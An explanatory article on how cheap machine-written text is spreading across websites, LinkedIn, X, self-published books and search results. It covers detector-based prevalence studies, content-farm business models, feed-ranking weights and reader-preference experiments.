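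Originality.ai, a rival vendor, has a higher figure with similar problems. PPC Land reports that the company judged 53.7% of 3,368 long LinkedIn posts to be likely AI-written. The posts came from only 99 influential accounts, and in Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai wrongly flagged more human text than Pangram did.

Both headlines about Pangram's data use the words "slop" or "spam", but as The Decoder points out, the study makes no claim about quality.

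### Whether the web reads differently now

Dolezal and colleagues used their sample to test six common complaints about AI text. For each of 33 months, they measured how much of the sample was AI text and how strongly the pages showed each fault, and checked whether the two rose together.

| Complaint | What they measured each month | Correlation with AI text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas are more alike | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
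| The tone is more cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Facts are less accurate | Share of claims that fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Pages cite fewer sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Text is longer and emptier | How much software could compress the text | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Styles are more alike | Three-character sequences that pages share | 0.24 | 0.17 |

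The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real link. Only the first two results have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Monthly correlations like these can easily mislead. AI text became much more common over these three years, so anything else that rose over the same period would correlate with it. If the Internet Archive gradually saved more shop pages, for example, the sample would become more cheerful even if models had written none of it. Comparing month-to-month changes would be a better test because it removes trends that both series share.

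The researchers also compared the two groups of pages directly. AI pages had an average positive-tone score of 0.70, against 0.34 for the others. This comparison avoids the problem with trends, but the two groups may contain different kinds of pages. AI text is more common on commercial sites, and businesses described themselves in positive terms long before ChatGPT.

Suppose that marketing pages score 0.9 and all other pages 0.2, whoever writes them. The mix of pages would explain the whole difference in tone if 71% of the AI pages and 20% of the human ones were marketing. That is a big gap, so the mix probably explains only part of the difference.

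The scoring software may have exaggerated the rest, because it was trained on tweets and read only the first 500 characters of each page, where welcome messages tend to appear. Text can also be positive without being puffery. For example, "We're delighted to be open on Sundays" is cheerful but makes no unsupported claim.

Studies that compare machine and human texts of the same kind don't find the same cheerfulness. According to the review by Terčon and Dobrovoljc, machine-written text was consistently more neutral in tone, but studies disagreed about whether it was more positive or more negative. One found less fear and anger in machine-written news, while another found machine-written hotel reviews more emotional than human ones. These comparisons suggest that some of the cheerfulness on the web comes from the kinds of pages people use AI for. But most of the studies used older models,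 and few looked at promotional text. The best test would compare pages with the same purpose, such as dentists' homepages, before and after their owners started using AI.

AI pages were 33% more similar to one another than human pages were, but both scores were low, at 0.0701 for AI pages and 0.0526 for human pages on a scale where identical pages score 1. Two random AI pages therefore usually have almost nothing in common. The difference could arise because models tend to repeat ideas, or because AI pages cover a narrower range of subjects, such as products and advice.

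### What the null results can't rule out

Dolezal and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy, links, density or style, but their tests could easily have missed a moderate effect. With only 33 months of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to count as significant.

The test of accuracy was especially weak. Fifty fact-checkers each looked at claims from five pages, so the study covered at most 250 pages, or fewer than eight a month. Also, only specific claims could fail the test, so empty text such as "great leaders listen" can make the web look more accurate.

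The newspaper study did find a difference in accuracy. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports invented claims in 41% of the articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated, which were 8.2 times as likely to contain them as those it labelled human-written. This doesn't contradict the web study, which compared whole months in which most pages were human-written. The difference may also be larger in newspapers because reporters check facts more carefully than most people who write for the web. Smaller newsrooms with less time for checking also use AI more, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

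The measures of density and style miss much of what readers complain about. The researchers measured density by how well text compresses. Repetitive text compresses well, but a vague sentence compresses no better than an informative one. To measure style, they counted the three-character sequences that pages shared. These counts depend heavily on the subject and on ordinary words such as "the", so they would hardly reflect the kind of sameness that people notice, such as starting every post with a rhetorical contrast.

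Most Americans believe that AI text is changing the web for the worse. Dolezal and colleagues surveyed 853 adults, asking each about some of the common complaints. The most widely held belief was that individual styles are giving way to a uniform voice (83%). Smaller majorities agreed that online writing feels more sanitised and cheerful (72%), that articles link to fewer sources (70%), that the range of ideas is shrinking (61%), and that text is getting longer with less substance (61%). People who rarely used AI or disliked it were more likely to agree.

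The paper found support for only two of the complaints and presents this as a gap between public perception and the evidence. But the public may well be right about style. Sourati and colleagues found that people's writing became less varied after ChatGPT appeared. Reading fifty LinkedIn posts a day may reveal repeated sentence patterns better than counting three-character sequences does.

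## Why it pays to publish in volume

A website that earns money from each view gains from publishing one more text whenever

> expected views × revenue per view > cost of the text

Suppose a site earns $5 per thousand views. An article that costs $50 needs 10,000 views to break even, while one that costs five cents needs 10. Few articles reach 10,000 views, but almost any page that turns up in search results can reach 10.

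When articles are cheap to produce, a publisher also doesn't have to guess what people want to read. Suppose a site publishes 1,000 articles and earns $5 per thousand views. Ten articles get 20,000 views each and the other 990 get five each, so the site earns about $1,025. If each article cost $50, the site would lose almost $49,000. At five cents each, it makes about $975, even though 990 of the articles earn less than they cost.

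An hour of editing at $30 also has to earn back its cost, which takes 6,000 extra views, so a publisher whose articles usually get a few dozen will skip it. The publisher would still prefer a good article to a bad one if a model could produce either for five cents, but has no financial reason to pay for improvements that don't attract more views.

Publishers may not make large profits from cheap production, because readers' time is limited. If publishers keep adding articles as long as the next one is profitable, views per article will fall until a new article barely covers its five-cent cost. Publishers could end up only slightly richer, even though readers would have far more text to sort through.

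### Content farms before AI

In the 2000s, several companies built this business with freelance writers, and critics called them content farms. The best documented is Demand Media, which owned the how-to site eHow. It produced about 6,000 articles and videos a day, according to *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (Shaver, 2010). Its software looked for topics that people searched for, advertisers bid on and few existing pages covered, then turned them into headlines for an editor to check. The company's chief executive said these assignments earned 4.9 times as much as ideas from editors.

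Poynter, a journalism institute, reported that Demand Media paid $15 an article. The company had worked out what advertisers would pay and cut its production costs to match. One of its writers commented under Shaver's guide that she could finish two or three articles in three hours, which came to $10 to $15 an hour.

Vator's *Demand Media files for IPO* (2010) gives the company's revenue as $11.81 per thousand pages in the first half of 2010. At that rate, an article needed about 1,270 views to cover the writer's fee, and more to cover the editor's. Those views could accumulate over several years, because articles such as a guide to crocheting a coat don't go out of date.

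The evidence on whether publishing in volume paid is mixed. Managing Greatness' *Demand Media* (2010) quotes Demand Media's claim that eHow articles from the third quarter of 2008 had achieved an internal rate of return of 58% by mid-2010, equivalent to earning 58% annual interest on the money spent on them. But Demand Media chose which quarter to report. Fortune's *Lack of demand for Demand Media* (2010) reports that the company as a whole lost $22 million in 2009 and $6 million in the first half of 2010, even though it spread the cost of its articles over five years.

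Both can be true, because the break-even calculation covers only the cost of one more text. A company also has to pay for software, offices and sales staff. Language models have made the text much cheaper but have reduced the other costs less, so a publisher has even more reason to spread those costs over as many texts as possible.

### What triggers payment

Writers and publishers can earn money from text in several ways, most of which depend on attention or a purchase. Some platforms restrict payment for machine-written text. The table shows what triggers payment when they do pay.

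| Source of income | What triggers payment | Whether quality matters |
|---|---|---|
| Display advertising | An ad appears on the reader's screen, or the reader clicks on it | Hardly: disappointed readers have already seen the ads |
| Affiliate links | A reader follows a link to a shop and buys something | The text has to persuade, but it needn't be accurate |
| Medium | Paying members spend time reading | Somewhat: members can leave a dull article |
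| X and Facebook | Posts attract views or reactions that qualify for payment | Only if better posts attract more attention |
| E-book sales on Amazon | A customer buys the book | Mostly afterwards, through reviews and refunds |
| Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription | Subscribers read pages of the book | Somewhat: readers can stop |
| Selling links | Another site's owner pays for a link | Hardly: nobody has to read the text |
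| Courses and publishing tools | A would-be publisher pays | Hardly: the seller earns the same however the customer's text turns out |

Advertisers often don't know where their ads appear, so they can't reliably avoid bad pages. In programmatic advertising, software sells each ad space automatically while the page loads. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues), a running count by the ratings company NewsGuard, notes that this system places ads regardless of a site's quality. As a result, well-known brands unintentionally fund content farms.

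Affiliate links can reward made-up claims. If a kettle review earns $2 per sale and one reader in 200 buys the kettle, the review earns $10 per thousand views. A false claim that the author used the kettle for six months may lead more readers to buy it, and adding that claim with a model costs almost nothing.

Machine-written books can make money with very few buyers. Amazon's usual royalty on a mid-priced e-book is 70%, so a $4.99 book earns about $3.49 per sale, which could cover the cost of generating the text of many such books. Customers choose a book by its cover, description and a short sample, all of which can be better than the rest of the book. Kindle Unlimited pays authors for each page read, which gives them more reason to hold a reader's interest but also rewards padding, as long as people keep reading.

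### What mostly machine-written sites sell

To learn who runs machine-written websites, researchers first have to find the sites without starting from known content farms. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) sampled sites from Common Crawl and from Bing's results for 10,000 how-to questions to find those whose informational text comes mostly from language models.

The researchers discarded pages with little prose or mostly repeated text, then ran the free detector Binoculars on 15 of the remaining pages from each site. A simple classifier used the spread of the 15 scores to judge the whole site. In tests, it wrongly flagged 0.12% of sites from 2014 and missed about 2% of sites that the researchers had filled with machine-written text. Judging 15 pages together cancels out many of the errors that make Binoculars unreliable on single pages.

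The method can miss sites built with newer models. After the website builder Wix overhauled its AI tool in September 2026, the classifier recognised none of 67 new test sites. It also missed every test site written by Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. The share of sites it flagged rose from 2% among those first archived in late 2022 to 25% in early 2025, then fell to about 21% in early 2026. He and Govindan suspect newer models explain the dip. Their results therefore mainly describe sites built with older models.

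Another language model sorted the sites by purpose. The shares below come from the paper's counts of 10,070 flagged sites and 13,851 others.

| Main purpose | Mostly machine-written | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Selling services | 36% | 29% |
| Publishing articles | 29% | 23% |
| Selling goods | 14% | 10% |
| Affiliate links and search traffic | 10% | 6% |
| Selling software | 3% | 3% |
| Personal sites and organisations | 2% | 20% |
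| Other | 6% | 8% |

The largest group consists of businesses such as plumbers, heating contractors and clinics. They publish text to advertise their services, not to earn money from views as content farms do. One repair job can pay for hundreds of pages.

In the Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of the flagged sites had a clear financial incentive, compared with 59.9% of the others. The gap disappeared among sites from Bing's results, perhaps because sites that answer how-to questions are commercial no matter who writes them.

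Flagged sites carried ads from Google's AdSense, which is open to small publishers, more often than other sites (16.9% against 12.1%). They were less likely to use advertising services that accept only better sites or get higher prices for ad space (3.7% against 6.3%). They were also less likely to ask for subscriptions or donations (3.1% against 8.6%) or to use newsletter tools. These differences suggest that their owners hope to earn from single visits and don't expect readers to return, in which case they lose little by disappointing them.

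The researchers found no ads or affiliate links on 1,506 of the flagged sites that publish articles, but they checked at most three pages per site for ads, so they probably missed some. Some of these sites looked like hobby projects about birds or gemstones, and others seemed abandoned.

One owner often had several sites. The largest group was 18 sites that sent their advertising income to one AdSense account. Each covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every post to one fictitious author with a machine-generated portrait. Together they had more than 290,000 posts. At Demand Media's rate of $15 each, these would have cost about $4.4 million. At five cents each, they would cost $14,500, which the owner would recover with an average of ten views per post at $5 per thousand views.

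Another group of 32 sites had no ads but linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links to improve websites' position in search results. The articles on jewellery or science served mainly as a place to put the links, so such a site can make money without any readers.

He and Govindan also found that sites published more after switching to machine-written text. Among sites in Bing's results that had regularly added pages before ChatGPT, the Internet Archive later captured 2.3 times as many new pages as before from the typical flagged site, and 0.7 times as many from the typical unflagged site. Owners who already planned to expand may have been more likely to adopt AI, so lower costs may not explain the whole difference.

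### How many content farms there are

NewsGuard counts a narrower group of sites, which it calls AI content farms. These are news or information sites that publish a substantial amount of AI content without significant human oversight, look as though people wrote them, and don't clearly disclose the use of AI. By 17 March 2026, Sadeghi and colleagues had found 3,006 such sites in 16 languages. A site can meet this definition even if its articles are accurate and well written, though the researchers say these sites often originate false claims.

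The Decoder reports that the count had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Doubling to 3,006 in a year averages about 125 new sites a month, so recent growth was much faster. Part of the increase may come from faster detection, since NewsGuard (2026) had begun using Pangram's software to find the sites.

The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 15,000 AI news sites in French alone (Jordaan, 2026, *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*). Fewer than 300 operators run most of them, an average of at least 25 sites each. Many of the sites translate or paraphrase articles by real journalists, which saves the cost of both reporting and writing.

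### Three ways to get visitors

When text costs almost nothing to produce, the main difficulty is attracting readers. Publishers can buy a site that already has readers, take over an abandoned web address, or pay for visits.

Brown Brothers Media, founded by three Australian brothers, bought established publications such as *Space Daily* and the food and travel site *VegOut*. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) found in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* that the company then filled these publications with thousands of AI-generated articles a month. The company claimed in 2025 that its network had passed 50 million page views a month. AV Club's *How one company got caught pumping out AI "journalism"* (2026) describes the company's earlier business as a human content farm with low-paid writers in Vietnam and the Philippines.

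The company's earnings aren't public, but at $5 per thousand views, 50 million views a month would bring in $250,000. The text for 5,000 articles a month would cost $250 at five cents each, or $75,000 at $15 each. On these assumptions, the business could have made money with human writers, but AI would make it considerably more profitable. The real figures depend on traffic that outsiders can't verify and on what the brothers paid for the publications.

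Most of the traffic seemed to come from Google, according to Harrison Dupré and Christian's follow-up, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026). Google could therefore cut off most of the business's readers. Brown Brothers Media stopped publishing, at least temporarily, within two weeks of the investigation.

An abandoned web address costs less than a working publication and may still have links and visitors. *Someone Has Brought Cambridge Analytica Back as a Zombie Slop Farm* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes how the political consultancy's old name became the address of an AI content farm. A WIRED investigation, summarised in Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*, found that one entrepreneur in Serbia had more than 2,000 revived sites, including that of the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily. In He and Govindan's sample, a third of the flagged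 sites in Bing's results that had existed before 2023 had previously been unused or dormant, compared with about 6% of other sites.

The network with the best-documented costs also reused old web addresses. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *Inside an AI Slop Factory*, describe more than 200 sites they call AutoBait, whose operators accidentally left their prompts in the sites' public code. The prompts were for slideshows with a paragraph and a realistic picture on each slide. One of the addresses had belonged to a financial blogger who died, according to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026).

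Each slide's picture cost four cents, so the pictures for the longest slideshows, at 56 slides, cost $2.24. The text was far cheaper. At the 50 to 70 words per slide specified in the prompt, a slideshow of that length has about 3,400 words, which would cost about five cents to generate with a language model priced at $10 per million tokens.

Every slide had room for eight ads. Someone who viewed all 56 slides would see at least 448 ads, which would earn about 45 cents if advertisers paid $1 per thousand. Five such readers would cover the cost of the page, but if readers left after five slides, it would take 56. This explains the prompt's instruction to put the most shocking points on the first five to ten slides.

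The figures from Nagornov and colleagues don't show that AutoBait made much money, although they describe everything beyond the production cost as "pure margin". They say such a network can produce tens of thousands of pages a month. If 20,000 of those pages had 56 slides each, the pictures would cost about $45,000, and the network would have to show 45 million ads at $1 per thousand to recover that. They report tens of millions of ad views in total. Shorter pages or higher ad rates would improve the result. The researchers work for DoubleVerify, which sells a tool that keeps ads off such sites, so it has a reason to make them sound lucrative.

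Other networks buy ads to attract visitors. Digiday's *AI 'girlfriend ads' are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes ads with AI-generated women that lead to pages full of other companies' ads. DoubleVerify estimated that one such network could earn in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The networks it studied received over two million visits a month combined. If a single network received two million visits a month and earned $240,000 a year, it would make $10 per thousand visits. To profit, it would have to pay less than a cent per visit, even if its text cost nothing.

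### Selling to would-be publishers

People who sell courses, websites and writing tools can make money even if their customers don't. A reporter at 404 Media paid $365.63 to set up an automated technology news site, using a freelancer from the marketplace Fiverr. Within a week the site had published dozens of short articles that ChatGPT wrote from other people's reporting. They were in perfect English and seemed accurate, so their main fault was plagiarism.

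At $5 per thousand views, the buyer of such a site needs about 73,000 views to recover the price, but the freelancer who sells it makes money from each sale regardless of traffic. The reporter found an industry of middlemen and services for people trying to profit from Google's search results.

Customers may also be paying for something they could do themselves. Harrison Dupré reports in *Sloperation Down* that the operator of the South Florida Standard, a fake local newspaper, said he could make a news site in under 20 minutes with a $10 web address and some AI tools. If anyone can start a site for $10, a buyer will face many competitors, which makes 73,000 views harder to reach. Course sellers have little reason to mention this, because they make their money from selling courses rather than from the traffic to a customer's site.

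### Attention as payment on LinkedIn

Most people who post on LinkedIn hope that a client, recruiter or employer will notice them, and don't expect to earn money from the post itself. The break-even calculation still applies, with the value of being noticed in place of advertising revenue.

Suppose a consultant earns $2,000 from a new client, and one post in 1,000 brings her one. Each post is then worth $2 to her on average. If she values her time at $60 an hour, a post that takes an hour to write loses her $58, while one that takes a minute with a chatbot gains her $1. She then has reason to post every day, even if she has nothing new to say. A better post might attract more clients, but she can't easily tell which post brought in which client, so she may never learn whether the extra work pays.

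Commenting can be an even easier way to get noticed. A comment shows the commenter's name, photograph and job title to people who read the post, so commenting on a popular post reaches an audience that someone else built. Even a comment that only praises and repeats the post works partly as an advertisement for the commenter, who may also hope for a comment in return.

Companies sell tools that write and publish such comments automatically. If a tool cost $30 a month and posted 50 comments a day, each would cost two cents, and its owner wouldn't have to read any of the posts. LinkedIn's chief product officer says the company blocks hundreds of thousands of automated slop comments every day, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*. He also says it stopped billions of other automated actions within a couple of months. These figures count blocked attempts,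 so they don't show how many machine-written comments get through. They may also leave out comments that people paste in from a chatbot by hand.

More posts give a platform more material to show alongside its ads, and it doesn't have to pay the writers. LinkedIn made posting easier with a tool called "enhance your post". But a platform also loses if its users get tired of reading what such tools produce. In July 2026, LinkedIn replaced the tool with one that proofreads posts without changing the writer's voice.

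## Why ranking systems and readers let it through

A machine-written post costs almost nothing to produce, but people have to see it before it can earn anything. Social platforms use software to choose who sees a post by predicting how people will react to it. A well-written post therefore has an advantage only if people react to it differently than they do to a poor one.

### How a feed scores a post

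When someone opens LinkedIn, software gathers candidate posts from the person's network and beyond. As Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, explain, a model trained on members' past behaviour then predicts how likely this person is to react to each post in various ways. LinkedIn weights these predictions, combines them into a score and ranks the posts by it, subject to some further rules. *Connected Content Retriever* (2026) gives the formula for an earlier step, which narrows down tens of thousands of candidates:

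> score = w1 × P(click) + w2 × P(like, comment or share) + w3 × P(long reading time)

P is a predicted probability, and LinkedIn sets the weights w1, w2 and w3.

Reading time is the reaction most likely to reflect quality, because people can stop reading a dull post. According to *LiRank* (2024), LinkedIn's model predicts whether someone will spend longer on a post than, for example, people do in 90% of comparable views. But a padded post also takes longer to read, and the time readers spend looking for a missing point counts as reading time too.

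X has published some of its weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code X released in August 2026, counts about sixty predictions, including these:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

X multiplies each reaction's weight by the predicted probability that a particular viewer will react that way, so a single report doesn't cancel 468 likes. Rare reactions have low probabilities, so they need large weights to affect the score.

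Suppose X predicts that a viewer has a 4% chance of liking an empty leadership post, has a 1% chance of replying, and will look at it for 10 seconds. These predictions add 0.02, 0.05 and 0.04 to the post's score, for a total of 0.11. A useful post about a four-day week might have the same chance of a like and a longer predicted viewing time of 15 seconds, but only a 0.4% chance of a reply. It scores 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.06, or 0.10, and ranks lower. The score doesn't include whether another manager copies the post's idea for staggering days off.

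X may also try to judge quality directly. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined an earlier code release, from 2025, and found that X's language model, Grok, can label posts and that some of these labels are used in filtering and ranking. But the release never defines "slop" or "low quality", and the Grok labels are off by default, so outsiders can't tell how much such labels affect the real feed.

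Reactions also attract more reactions. Hertel and colleagues found that LinkedIn's model predicted long reading times noticeably better when its inputs included the post's existing popularity. Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* reports that a post with many comments is more likely to reach other people. An automated comment that only praises and restates a post can therefore help both its sender and the post's author.

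### Ten careful posts against a thousand poor ones

Most posts reach few people, and luck helps decide which ones take off. If each post has a probability p of becoming a hit, the chance that at least one of n posts does is

> 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each careful post has a 1% chance of becoming a hit, ten of them have a 9.6% chance of producing at least one. A thousand poor posts with a 0.1% chance each have a 63% chance, even though each careful post is ten times as likely to succeed. The two strategies would be equally likely to produce a hit if a poor post were about a hundred times less likely to succeed than a careful one.

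The example assumes that each post succeeds or fails independently, and that posting more doesn't lower the next post's chance of success. The table shows what happens when these assumptions don't hold.

| Poor posts | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| A thousand, as above | 63% |
| A limit of 100 posts | 9.5% |
| A penalty cuts the chance to 0.01% after 50 posts | 13.5% |
| Half the time the platform blocks all thousand; otherwise each has a 0.2% chance | 43% |

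A limit of 100 posts removes the advantage entirely. In the last row, the posts are so alike that they succeed or fail together. The average number of hits is still one, but the hits are concentrated in the cases where the platform doesn't notice.

The example also treats all hits as equally valuable. A consultant who wants clients may gain more from a careful post that 500 people read than from an empty one that 50,000 people scroll past. Someone paid by the view doesn't have that incentive to write carefully.

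X discourages repetition by lowering the scores of posts by the same author when they compete for places in one person's feed. The first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%, down to a minimum of 25%. This does little to stop someone who spreads posts over many weeks or accounts. X also sometimes raises a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around 15th place in a feed. This helps newcomers, but it also gives people with many small accounts more chances of a popular post.

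Book sales offer a way to test the effect of volume. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI detection on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon and matched each one to its daily sales. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text.

| Detected AI text | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of the best-selling 5% |
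|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 72% | 73% |
| More than a quarter of the book | 20% | 12% | 10% |

The remaining books had smaller amounts of AI text. Based on these shares, a book with substantial AI text was a bit over 40% as likely to reach the best-selling 5% as one with none. At those odds, an author who switched to AI would have more best-sellers if they published at least 2.3 times as many books. Of 385 authors who kept releasing such books after their first, 287 increased their monthly output. One novelist, writing as Coral Hart, reportedly released more than 200 romances under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of fewer than 250 per book.

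Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that these books dilute the market, leaving less money for each title. Among novels with no AI text, average revenue around launch fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. AI books may have caused this, but more competition from other human authors or a change in taste could also explain it. The researchers also report that the number of books with sales in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only ninefold. This is weaker evidence because the sample includes only books published since January 2023, so it started almost empty.

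### When readers can't see the care in advance

The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in the used-car market in 1970. *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) summarises his argument. Sellers know which cars are defective ("lemons" in American slang), but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. Suppose half the cars are lemons, and buyers value a good car at $10,000 and a lemon at $4,000. Buyers will pay the average value, $7,000, for any car. Owners who want at least $8,000 for a good car then keep it, which leaves only lemons, and the price falls to $4,000.

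An advertising-funded website earns money when readers open an article, before they can judge its quality. If two articles have equally attractive headlines and get the same number of views, they earn the same, so the writer who spent more to write carefully makes less profit. If careful writers give up, readers learn to expect less from every headline and click less often, which also reduces what the remaining careful writers earn.

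This comparison fits posts by strangers and pages found through search better than it fits newsletters. Buyers rarely return to the same used-car seller, but readers can follow a writer they like and avoid one who disappointed them. A publication's name can also reassure readers, as a dealer's guarantee can reassure buyers in Akerlof's market. This may help explain why some content farms buy established publications.

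### What models of platforms predict

Economists have built several formal models of platforms where people and AI compete. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) reviews one by Yuan and colleagues with a result close to Akerlof's. In that model, unless the platform charges for using AI, so many low-quality creators adopt it that high-quality creators leave.

Chaimanowong's own model produces a problem even when AI text is as good as human text. Each writer can write by hand about their own subject, which takes effort, or use AI for free and accept whatever subject comes out. They can also write nothing. Readers react only to posts on subjects they like, so what a post earns depends on how crowded its subject is:

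> earnings per post = writer's share × (share of readers interested / posts on the subject per writer)^alpha

Alpha is between 0 and 1 and determines how strongly crowding reduces earnings. Suppose half the readers want posts about leadership and half want posts about baking, but nine in ten AI posts are about leadership. If every writer uses AI and alpha is 0.5, a baking post earns three times as much as a leadership post, and total reactions are about 11% lower than if posts were split evenly between the two topics. A baker could earn more by writing her own posts about baking, but she won't if the extra income isn't worth the effort.

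Chaimanowong concludes that, without intervention, AI posts will flood some subjects and leave too few posts on others. Chaimanowong proposes that the platform use some of its revenue to make hand-written posts on valuable subjects worth the effort, which doesn't require detecting AI text.

Other work reaches a different conclusion about niche subjects. *The Influence of Generative AI on Content Platforms* (Zhang, 2024) also predicts oversupply and more traffic for the most popular creators, but finds more opportunities for niche content. Kommers and colleagues likewise argue that cheap production can serve audiences too small to cover the cost of human work. The outcome depends largely on whether writers tell the model what to write about. A writer can get a post about sourdough in cold kitchens by asking for it, but a request for "a post that will do well" will probably produce one on a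 crowded subject.

*Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (2024) is more hopeful that human writers and generative AI can coexist, though it warns that AI text will get worse if good human writers give up. Labels don't always help. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), requiring creators to disclose AI use discourages them from using it, which raises average quality if AI content is worse than human content but lowers it if AI content is better.

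All these results follow from the models' assumptions. The most important assumption for a platform is whether people like machine-written text less, which researchers can test.

### What readers choose when they don't know the author

General readers often like machine-written text at least as much as human writing when they don't know which is which. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of excerpts. When the models worked only from prompts and examples, the trained writers preferred the human excerpts for writing quality by odds of about eight to one. General readers chose the AI excerpt in 50–62% of trials, depending on the model.

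General readers barely agreed about quality, with a kappa of 0.08 compared with 0.41 among trained writers, so their average preference for AI prose doesn't mean that most people like it. But many don't mind it, and a feed that counts everyone's reactions equally will mostly reflect the views of people without training in writing.

AI-generated text may appeal to readers partly because it is easy to read. Participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) compared pairs of texts and found the human one easier to read only about 30% of the time. But they tended to assume that the easier text was human, so readers who want to avoid machine writing may choose it by mistake.

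Machine-written text can also get more engagement. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals written by people and by language models. The models' appeals scored 0.64 for engagement and the human ones 0.54, a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Machine-written appeals did worse when personalised for the wrong reader, so the advantage depends on how senders use the model.

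None of these experiments tested the kind of LinkedIn post people complain about. They compared texts written for the same task, and a novel excerpt or a donation appeal gives the model more to work with than a request for a post about leadership. People's preference for chatbots that take their side in a quarrel is a separate matter, since a published post usually flatters its author or a company, not the reader.

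### Whether a label changes the verdict

Learning that AI wrote a text can make people like it less. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) had people choose between literary passages written by a person and by AI. People who saw correct labels chose the AI passage 47.8% of the time, significantly less often than people who saw no labels. Two repetitions with different wording showed much the same bias, even when the label credited "an award-winning AI".

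*Know Your Author* (2026), a preregistered experiment with short stories, found that authorship labels had no significant effect on ratings. Average ratings were 4.72 for stories labelled as human, 4.52 for those labelled as AI and 4.37 for those with no label. The unlabelled stories should have scored higher than those labelled as AI if the AI label simply lowered ratings. But with about 250 readers divided among the three groups, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than about 0.4 points.

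The two studies may conflict because they asked different questions. Someone choosing between two labelled passages can pick the one labelled human, whereas someone rating a single story has to decide how good it is. Labels may also raise readers' opinion of human writing more than they lower their opinion of AI writing. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one participant rated a report highly because its author, described as not having used AI, seemed intelligent and sincere. The researchers compare this with the premium people pay for handmade goods.

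Even a strong dislike of AI labels would have little effect on most feeds, because people who publish machine-written text seldom disclose it.

### How machine-written posts do in practice

Machine-written text does less well on real platforms than in the blind comparisons. According to *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024), Medium articles that a detector classified as machine-written received fewer likes and comments. The gap was fairly small, but it appeared among authors with few followers and among those with many, so a smaller audience doesn't fully explain it.

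*@GrokSet* (2026) compared Grok's replies on X with human replies in the same conversations and found that Grok's received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies. Everyone can see that Grok is a chatbot, so the difference combines the effect of the text with the effect of knowing who wrote it. People may also have little to add after a chatbot answers a factual question.

Several explanations could reconcile these results with the experiments. Careful authors may be less likely to use AI, so an AI-written article on Medium may do badly because its author had little to say. Readers may also recognise some machine writing without a label. Or they may tire of it after seeing many similar posts, which can't be measured in an experiment with one pair of texts. A study could separate the author's effect from the text's by randomly assigning authors to write with or without AI and publishing their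 work under their own names.

A publisher can profit from machine-written posts even if readers like each one less. If a generated post gets 10% fewer reactions than a human-written one, a publisher who replaces one human-written post with two generated ones gets 80% more reactions in total, as long as the second doesn't take readers from the first. Feeds would need to penalise poor posts much more heavily than this to make publishing in volume unprofitable.

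### How much of it turns up in search

Machine-written articles are much rarer in Google's results than among new articles. Graphite's *AI-Generated Content Does Not Perform In Search* examined the first two pages of results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. A detector classified 14% of the English articles and listicles as machine-written, compared with roughly half of newly published ones in a separate Graphite count. Only 7% of the articles ranked first were machine-written.

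The true shares may be even lower. Graphite had estimated that its detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of machine-written ones. If those error rates held here, about 10% of the ranked articles and 3% of those in first place were machine-written. An earlier study by the agency, *Pure AI Content Rarely Ranks*, used a different detector and classified 3% of pages as almost entirely AI-generated and 12% as more than half AI-generated.

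These figures don't show that Google detects machine writing or ranks it lower for that reason. Search results include old articles, many from before ChatGPT existed, that have had years to attract links. AI text is also more common on sites that few others link to, which would probably rank lower whoever wrote their articles. Graphite found that human-written pages ranked higher than machine-written ones for the same search terms, but it didn't adjust for age or links. Comparing articles of the same age on similar sites would be more informative.

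Machine-written sites can appear in a large share of searches even if they make up a small share of results. He and Govindan found that 13.6% of the sites in Bing's results for how-to questions were mostly machine-written, compared with 20.9% of sites in Common Crawl. Yet about two-thirds of the searches returned at least one such site in the top 20 results. If each of the 20 results independently had a 5% chance of being from such a site, 64% of searches would include at least one. People seldom read all 20 results, so they would open such a page in fewer searches.

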